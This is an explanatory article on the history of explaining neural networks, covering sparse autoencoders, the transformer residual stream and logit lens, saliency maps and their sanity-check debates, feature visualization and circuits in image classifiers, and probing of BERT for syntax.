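# Sparse autoencoders and the history of explaining language models, from saliency maps to residual-stream features

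## What there is to explain inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the vectors inside a larger one. Each vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could recognise, such as a particular city or a bug in a piece of code. Since 2023 SAEs have been a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its output.

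The work is necessary because nobody writes the inside of a language model by hand. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Testing the finished model from outside is not enough, because two models can give the same answers on a test while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails on new data. The problem predates language models. Researchers were already asking in the 1980s how a network could spread one concept over many units, and SAEs descend from sparse coding, a technique of the 1990s.

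### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and outputs a score for every token on that list. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed one short question through GPT2-medium, a 24-layer model. Their prompt gives the capital of France as an example, followed by "What is the capital of Poland?" and a blank for the answer. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Every layer then changes these vectors in two steps.

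The attention step is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point by taking their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector. In the Polish question, the model has to produce the answer at the end of the prompt, a few tokens after the word "Poland", so one or more heads must carry information about the country to the last token.

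The second step is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Its hidden layer usually has about four times as many units as the vector has entries. Each hidden unit, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the original transformer replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then uses the result to scale a fixed vector of its own. The block adds these scaled vectors to the token's vector.

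After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into the 50,257 scores. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) noticed that applying the same matrix to vectors from the middle layers often gives sensible guesses. Merullo and his co-authors used this method, called the logit lens, to watch the answer form. Nothing relevant appeared in the first several layers. By layer 18, the top-scoring token was "Poland". The MLP in layer 19 then added a vector, and the top token became "Warsaw" and did not change again.

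They then copied that added vector into other runs of the model. The new prompts were nonsense, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, with nothing to suggest a capital as the answer. The vector made "Beijing" the model's top prediction. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third. It reached first place in 21.3 percent of cases, but in about 37 percent the vector had essentially no effect. The mechanism seemed to apply only where each item has a single answer, as a country has one capital.

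The logit lens can only show what already looks like a prediction of the next token, and nostalgebraist warned that the vectors probably hold other information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, the lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21.

### The residual stream

The two steps of a layer fit in one line. Write x(l) for a token's vector as it enters layer l. Then

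x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that within each layer, attention adds its output to the vector first, and the MLP takes the result as its input. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added so far. This running total, one for each token, is the residual stream.

The name "residual stream" comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the stream as a communication channel, which layers use to pass information to one another and which does no processing of its own. Researchers therefore say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes to" it when it later adds something back. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until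 a later component subtracts it.

This additive structure makes transformers easier to interpret. In most neural networks, each layer replaces the previous layer's output, so by the middle of the network the separate contributions have been through many nonlinear functions. In a transformer, one can split the vector that decodes to "Warsaw" into its terms and measure how much the layer-19 MLP contributed.

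The formula leaves out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation. In GPT-2 and most later models, it acts only on the copy of the vector that each block takes as input, so the sum itself is unchanged. The original transformer normalised after each addition, so its running vector was not strictly a plain sum.

Some of the newest models have several parallel residual vectors for each token instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes such a model, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Before each block, learned weights combine the parallel vectors into one vector of ordinary width. The block computes as usual, then further weights spread its output over the parallel vectors and mix those vectors with one another. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) has four parallel vectors per token.

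Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two of them to zero at a time, and then restored one of the two. Restoring one stream undid between 58 and 84 percent of the damage to the model's predictions on average, depending on the pair, so the streams overlap a good deal in content but are not interchangeable. Anyone training an SAE on such a model must first decide which vector to train it on, a choice that did not arise in the classic experiments on GPT-2 and its relatives.

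### Activations, directions and features

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every prompt. At one layer and one token, the activations form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, usually scaled to length one. The dot product of a vector with the direction measures how much of the pattern the vector contains. Suppose a residual stream had only three entries and held the vector (2, 1, −1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stood for "capital city". The dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2. If an MLP then adds twice that direction, the vector becomes (3.2, 2.6, −1) and the dot product rises to 4. For a direction at right angles to the first, such as (0.8, −0.6,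 0), the dot product is 1 both before and after the addition. If the two directions were not at right angles, adding the first would also change the dot product with the second.

In this example, the property "capital city" is spread across two entries of the vector, so someone who inspected the entries one by one would miss it. Real residual streams pose the same difficulty at a much larger scale. Elhage and her co-authors observed that rotating the whole stream, and adjusting all the matrices that interact with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any particular entry to mean something.

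Neurons in the MLP are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes them natural candidates for units of meaning. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be "very convenient" if neurons matched interpretable features of the input, then explain why they often do not.

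A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, and most of the field assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that the structure both predict the concept and have a causal effect on behaviour that involves it. They also distinguish two forms of the assumption about directions. The weak form holds that some concepts have directions. Plenty of evidence supports it, including experiments in which adding a single direction changes what a model writes. The strong form holds that the activations as a whole are approximately a sum of such directions. The evidence for this form is mixed, since researchers have found representations that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. An SAE relies on the strong form because it describes every vector as a sum of directions.

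Finding the directions would be difficult even if the strong form were true. If each MLP has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, the MLPs in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them write into it. Elhage et al. expected vectors like the stream's to be unusually hard to interpret.

### What the transformer changed for interpreters

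In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer to translate between languages. Their base model was small by later standards, with six layers in each of its two halves, vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per attention layer. They discuss interpretability only in a short passage, which mentions as a "side benefit" that attention might make models easier to interpret, and in a few pictures at the end. One picture shows heads in layer 5 that link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase. In another, two heads connect "its" to the word it apparently refers to.

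These pictures were attractive because the model already computes the attention weights they show. A head's weights are positive, sum to one and correspond to words, so anyone can draw them as lines between the words of a sentence. The weights record where a head took its information from, but not what it copied or whether the final output depended on it.

The additive vector drew less notice. Vaswani and his co-authors took residual connections from image recognition, where they help very deep networks to train, and described them in a couple of sentences. Four years later, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* made this vector, a running sum, central to its account of how transformers compute. The vector mattered more to the history of SAEs than attention maps did, because it gave researchers one vector per token, with the same width at every layer, that everything in the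 model passes through.

The transformer also gave researchers common models to study. By 2018 transformers were in most of the leading language systems, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts, and it had become normal to pretrain one large model on general text and adapt it afterwards. Google released BERT that year, and outside researchers took it up more eagerly than any other model. Two years later, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of it. Part of the reason was that most groups couldn't afford to train models of this size repeatedly, so they examined the one that existed. Researchers did the same with GPT-2. Sharing models let one group check another's findings on the same weights, but it also means that much of what the field knows concerns a handful of small, ageing models.

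### Three questions about one answer

When a model answers "Warsaw", a person might want to know which parts of the prompt mattered. Saliency maps and other attribution methods score each part of the input for its effect on the output. A good one would presumably give "Poland" and "capital" high scores, but it wouldn't show what the model computed between the prompt and the answer.

One can instead ask what information is present at a given point inside the model. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, might recover the country from the layer-18 vector, or the continent, or whether the prompt is a question. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it.

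An explanation can also describe the computation the model carried out, for instance that attention brought the country to the last position and the layer-19 MLP then added a vector that turned the country into its capital. To test such a claim, researchers must remove, replace or add something inside the model and see whether the output changes as expected from the explanation. Copying the capital-city vector into a nonsense prompt was one such intervention. Interventions give the strongest evidence of the three approaches but take the most time and resources. Even then, the explanation may cover only one of several routes by which the model reaches its answer.

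Much of the later argument about SAEs is about which of these questions they answer. An SAE shows what information is present, much as a probe does, but nobody has to name the property in advance. Barez and colleagues class SAEs as a mechanistic method but caution that many of the features SAEs extract may have no causal role. Finding that an SAE unit is active on Polish cities does not show that the model uses that direction to produce "Warsaw".

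| Date | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Saliency maps score the pixels of an image by their effect on a classifier's output |
| 2015–2017 | Probes spread through research on language networks |
| June 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues publish the transformer |
| 2018 | Google releases BERT |
| 2019 | Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output |
| 2020 | The "Circuits" project traces connections between neurons in image classifiers |
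| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues name the residual stream and describe induction heads, which continue repeated patterns |
| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* explains how a network can store more features than it has dimensions |
| Autumn 2023 | Two groups publish SAEs trained on small language models |
| Mid-2024 | SAEs reach models with billions of parameters and extract millions of features |
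| 2025 | Comparisons with simpler methods lower expectations of SAEs |
| 2026 | SAEs compete with transcoders, plain neurons and verbal descriptions of activations, while some large open models adopt several residual streams |

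## Saliency maps and neuron pictures in image classifiers

Researchers developed the first widely used tools for explaining deep networks on image classifiers, several years before the transformer existed. An image classifier takes the colour values of every pixel and outputs a score for each class, such as "tennis ball" or "pomeranian", on a fixed list. Most classifiers of the period were convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small learned filters across its input and passes the results to the next layer. In 2012 one of these networks won the ImageNet photo-labelling competition with an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.1 percent for the runner-up. Other groups quickly adopted the design, though nobody could say in much detail what such a network had learned.

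### Scoring pixels by their effect

A linear classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this reasoning to deep networks, which are not linear but behave almost linearly very close to any particular image. If S(I) is the score of one class for an image I, then near a given photograph I₀

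S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient. Each of its entries measures how fast the class score would change with a slight change in one pixel value. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values and so three entries, and Simonyan and his co-authors used the largest absolute value among them as the pixel's score. A saliency map is an image of these scores, with brighter pixels for higher scores.

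They tested the maps by using them to find objects. Their procedure treated the most salient 5 percent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 percent as samples of the background, separated the two by colour, and drew a box around the largest connected region. This method had an error rate of 46.4 percent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner. However, the winner had trained on images with boxes already drawn, while this network had received only class labels. The gradient therefore carries information about where an object is. It is harder to establish whether the classifier relied on those pixels, since a network can also recognise an object from its surroundings.

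Zeiler and Fergus (2013) addressed that problem in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier, and repeated this with the square in different positions. They then mapped the probability of the correct class for each position. In one photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball".

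Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the most active feature map in the network's fifth layer. A feature map is the grid of activations that a convolutional filter produces. In a photograph of a car, the most active map responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the most active map responded to faces, while the output depended on a dog. A feature map can thus be highly active without having much effect on the output.

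This method, called occlusion, measures the effect of a real change to the input, whereas the gradient only estimates the effect of a tiny one. It requires running the network once for each position of the square. The grey patch also makes the photograph unlike any in the training data, and this alone may lower the score.

### Integrated gradients

The plain gradient has a weakness that a function of one variable is enough to expose. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used

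f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises in a straight line until x = 1, where it reaches 1, and stays there for all larger values. Suppose the input is x = 2. The output is 1 instead of 0, and x is the only thing that could have caused the difference, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there. A saliency map would give x no credit at all. Something similar can happen in a classifier when the evidence for a class is already so strong that a little more or less makes no difference.

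Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. It then adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of the i-th input value is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 to 1, gradually turning the baseline into the input. In the example the baseline is 0, the input is 2 and the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network one approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

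The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and his co-authors derived the method from such requirements because they could not find an experiment that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model. One requirement is that if an input differs from the baseline in only one value and the output also differs, that value must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement. Another, implementation invariance, is that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently.

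These requirements leave some choices open. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing gives half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model relies on it, because x_i − x′_i is zero.

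Implementation invariance makes sense for assigning credit among inputs. It also means that integrated gradients cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, so even a complete and correct set of scores would not explain how a network computes its outputs.

### Scrambling the network

By 2018 there were many ways to draw a saliency map, and researchers often judged the methods by how convincing their maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased.

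They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the input. After each step they redrew the maps for the same photographs. A separate experiment used smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned no true connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

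| Method | How it scores pixels | What happened to the map under random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score with respect to each pixel | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Stayed almost the same |
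| Guided GradCAM | Product of guided backpropagation and GradCAM | Stayed almost the same |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Kept the object's outline, but the signs of the scores changed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed along a line from the baseline | Kept the object's outline, but the signs of the scores changed |

Tests with shuffled labels gave similar results. When a network had memorised randomly assigned labels, its gradient maps changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of CT scans. If a method produces the same maps after the diagnoses are shuffled, those maps cannot explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

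Guided backpropagation produced some of the cleanest maps, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that involves no trained model. This is partly due to the architecture. Even in a network with one random convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern differs between edges and uniform areas. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also multiply the gradient by the pixel value, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. A person who sees the outline of a bird on a map for "bird" is likely to accept the map as an explanation.

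### Disputes over the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected early. In *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, they repeated the analysis on handwritten digits. The workshop paper had discarded the signs of the scores and compared maps by rank correlation. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero under any network, which pushes the correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left those pixels out, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as for two unrelated random vectors multiplied by the same digit. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

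*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* accordingly reports correlations both with and without signs. The objection is a good defense of the numbers that integrated gradients produces but a weaker defense of the pictures, since people usually looked at maps without signs. Sundararajan and Taly themselves wrote that they had not shown such methods to be trustworthy.

Later work mostly strengthened the case against guided backpropagation and its relatives. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf examined eight methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule, and found that seven of them ignored the weights of the later layers. They proved why for three of the seven. These methods pass only positive amounts of relevance from each layer to the one below, which amounts to multiplying a long series of matrices with no negative entries. The product approaches a matrix that turns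 every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the map comes out the same for every class. In one photograph, the map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles Spaniel". *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified did respond to random weights.

The test also drew criticism. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the correct map and the map of an untrained network may both outline the digit. They built tasks in which the two should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed the test here, because it highlighted only the espresso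 in the trained network but both halves in an untrained one. On tasks like these, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to show which method is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with occlusion and found that the two ranked methods in nearly opposite orders. When they covered the regions that each map marked as important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. One reason they gave for the conflict is that a map of pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. The other is that after randomising only the upper layers, the lower layers still respond to a fish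 and not to the water around it, so even an accurate map should keep some of its shape. The effect is stronger in ResNets, image classifiers that add each block's output to a running sum much as transformers do. Randomising one layer of a ResNet often left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

None of these critics disputed that a map must depend on the model it is supposed to explain. The proof by Sixt and colleagues is the firmest result of the debate, because it identifies a cause and does not rest on how similar two pictures look. Passing the randomisation test establishes very little, but the test is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the standard measures, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies a revised version to satellite images. That version measures how much more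 complex a map becomes when the weights are random, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. Researchers have since applied randomisation tests to SAEs too.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

A saliency map is about one image. To learn what a unit inside the network responds to in general, one can use the same gradient to make a new image. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the activation of a chosen neuron, changes the pixels slightly so that the activation rises, and repeats this many times. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to whole classes, searching for the image that maximises

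S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and λ sets how heavily. They maximised the raw score instead of the probability, since the network can also give a class a high probability by scoring every other class low.

Another option is to look at the photographs that activate a unit most, but these can mislead. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map whose top photographs seemed to have nothing in common. They ran the network's operations backwards from the activation to the pixels, and the resulting pictures showed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background. Optimising an image to activate the unit also helps, because everything in the image is there to raise the activation.

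*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and co-authors, turned the technique into a practical tool. It presents pictures for the units of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1. Simple optimisation tends to produce fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. One remedy is to blur the image a little at each step. Another is to shift, rotate or resize it at random, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes remain. A third is to restrict the search to images from a separate model of what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the added model.

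A single optimised image can also give too narrow a view of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the procedure generated several images at once and favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the neuron were consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

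In a later layer, mixed4e, the same approach produced images of cats, foxes and the bodies of cars for a single neuron, unit 55, and no broader description covered all three. *Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. The obvious alternative was a direction that combines several neurons. Pictures of randomly chosen directions were often interpretable, though less often than pictures of single neurons. The researchers wrote that they had almost no idea how to find the meaningful directions, or whether any existed. Later work used SAEs to search for them.

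### From neurons to circuits

Even a perfect picture of a neuron does not show how the network builds that neuron's response or what later layers do with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to answer both questions by reading the weights between neurons. The group, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and put forward three claims that they called speculative:

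- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

The evidence for the claim about features comes from a few examples, and the best are curve detectors. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. Images optimised to activate them contain curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves at the right angle also activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. They also set weights by hand, following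 their account of how curve detection works, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

The weights from an earlier, simpler detector to a curve detector form a small grid, with one number for each position. If the earlier detector responds to curves at a similar angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The curve detector in effect responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights in the same places. A larger circuit spanning four layers recognises dogs' heads. Some of its neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Neurons in the circuit's last layer respond to heads facing either way.

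Olah and his co-authors had the least evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), but they described this evidence as anecdotal. Olah was more confident in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, where he said he found it most remarkable that the same circuits formed as well as the same features.

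*Zoom In* uses the same cat-and-car neuron, unit 55, as its main example of what it calls a polysemantic neuron. It lists the neuron's triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimised images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which counts against the idea that the neuron responds to some abstract shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. Neurons like this one are a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time.

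A second example suggested where such neurons might come from. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars, using features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Its strongest connections to the next layer led to a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another car neuron. The network could already detect cars on their own, so difficulty telling cars from dogs could not explain why it appeared to mix them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. In 2020, this gave the group a reason to think that the features were intact and only their assignment to neurons was tangled. The example was a single circuit in a single network, though, and in 2026 Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* called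 the interpretation an error.

*Zoom In* also proposed a different standard of evidence from the one used in work on saliency. Researchers usually evaluated an interpretability method by its benchmark score or by whether it helped users. Olah and his co-authors wanted to study networks as biologists study organisms, by making falsifiable claims about particular parts. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But a claim about a dozen neurons explains little of the whole network's behaviour, and the authors could only hope that many small claims would eventually explain it together.

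Olah began using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, he coined it to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly doubted after tests such as those by Adebayo and his co-authors. The contrast made most sense in image research, where interpretability mostly meant saliency. Language researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally, and were already training probes on activations, studying single neurons and mapping attention.

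## Probing BERT and reading its attention

Language researchers did most of this work on BERT, Google's transformer from 2018. Each attention head in BERT can draw on the whole passage, not just the current token and earlier ones as in GPT-2. Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of English, with two tasks. In the first, the model predicted words that had been replaced by a marker, using the words on both sides. In the second, it predicted whether the second half of the input followed the first in the original text or came from somewhere else. The base version has 110 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the large version has 24 layers.

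*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reported that models adapted from BERT dominated the rankings for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, but that the reasons for their success were unclear. The training text did not label nouns, subjects or clauses. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published many papers, soon known as BERTology, on whether the model had learned grammar anyway.

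Rogers and her co-authors' survey of research on BERT describes three main approaches: giving the model sentences with blanks to fill, training probes on its activations, and analysing its attention weights. The fill-in-the-blank tests gave mixed results. BERT gave higher probabilities to verbs that agreed with their subjects, even in meaningless sentences with a distracting clause in between. But its predictions stayed the same when a researcher shuffled the word order or deleted the subject. Either its grammar was incomplete or it could often fill the blank without using grammar. Researchers could not tell which from the outputs alone, but the other two approaches let them examine the inside of the model.

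### Training a probe

The probes that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews predict linguistic properties. To build one, a researcher needs sentences with labels, such as the part of speech of every word. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, saves each word's vector h at a chosen layer, and trains the classifier on these vectors. The simplest version is linear:

scores = A h + b

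where the matrix A and the vector b are the only things that training changes, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The model itself stays frozen, since otherwise it could rearrange its vectors to suit the task. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences and repeats the procedure at other layers to see where the property is easiest to read.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT on eight tasks using edge probing, a design from earlier work by Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019). The probe received only BERT's vectors for the words it had to label. When classifying "Toronto" as a city or an organisation, for example, it had no vectors for the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context had to come from BERT's vectors for "Toronto".

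They trained a series of probes for each task. The first saw only layer 0, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context, and each later probe saw one more layer. The gain from layer l was

Δ(l) = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l−1

Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, gives a rough depth at which the probe starts to get the answer right. A second measure is which layers a single probe weights most heavily when it can combine all of them.

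The tasks came out in the same order on both measures: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies (which word depends on which), semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software performed much the same steps in sequence. But the measures differed on depth. In the 24-layer model, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the heaviest weights fell in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and his co-authors attributed this to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. In one dataset, 89 percent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

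Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. After identifying it as the thing being smoked, they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team.

The order is less certain than the title suggests. Rogers and her co-authors report that another group, using different tasks, found parts of speech easiest to read in the middle layers. Researchers agreed more widely that syntax in general is most prominent there.

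### Syntax trees as distances

A syntax tree links all the words of a sentence, whereas a part of speech belongs to one word. In "The dog that bit the cats barked", "cats" is next to "barked", but the tree connects "barked" directly to "dog". In the tree, "cats" is three steps from "barked", through "bit" and "dog".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these step counts in the geometry of the vectors. Their probe is a single matrix B, and the distance it predicts between words i and j is

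d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B until the predicted distances match the number of steps between words in trees that linguists have drawn. For a new sentence, an algorithm predicts the tree by joining the words with the shortest total distance.

The distance is squared because squared lengths add up along steps at right angles. If every link in the tree is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words three links apart have a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. This equals the number of links, whereas the ordinary distance would be about 1.73.

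Ignoring direction, the probe recovered about 80 percent of the links from BERT. It worked best on layers 6 to 9 of the base model and 14 to 19 of the large one. Hewitt and Manning found no such matrix for their baseline representations and concluded that entire trees are implicit in the vectors of BERT and of ELMo, a slightly older recurrent model. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up in which one matrix recovered tree distances from a multilingual BERT in every language tested.

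This was some of the best early evidence that a language model stores a complex structure in a simple linear form, but it does not establish that the structure is abstract grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether such probes detect syntax itself or statistical cues that correlate with it.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a model trained on thousands of labelled examples. If it tags "walk" as a verb, BERT's vector may represent the word's grammatical role in the sentence. Or the vector may only identify the word as "walk", and the probe may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb.

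Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can memorise. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as

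selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags, but it could memorise most of the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

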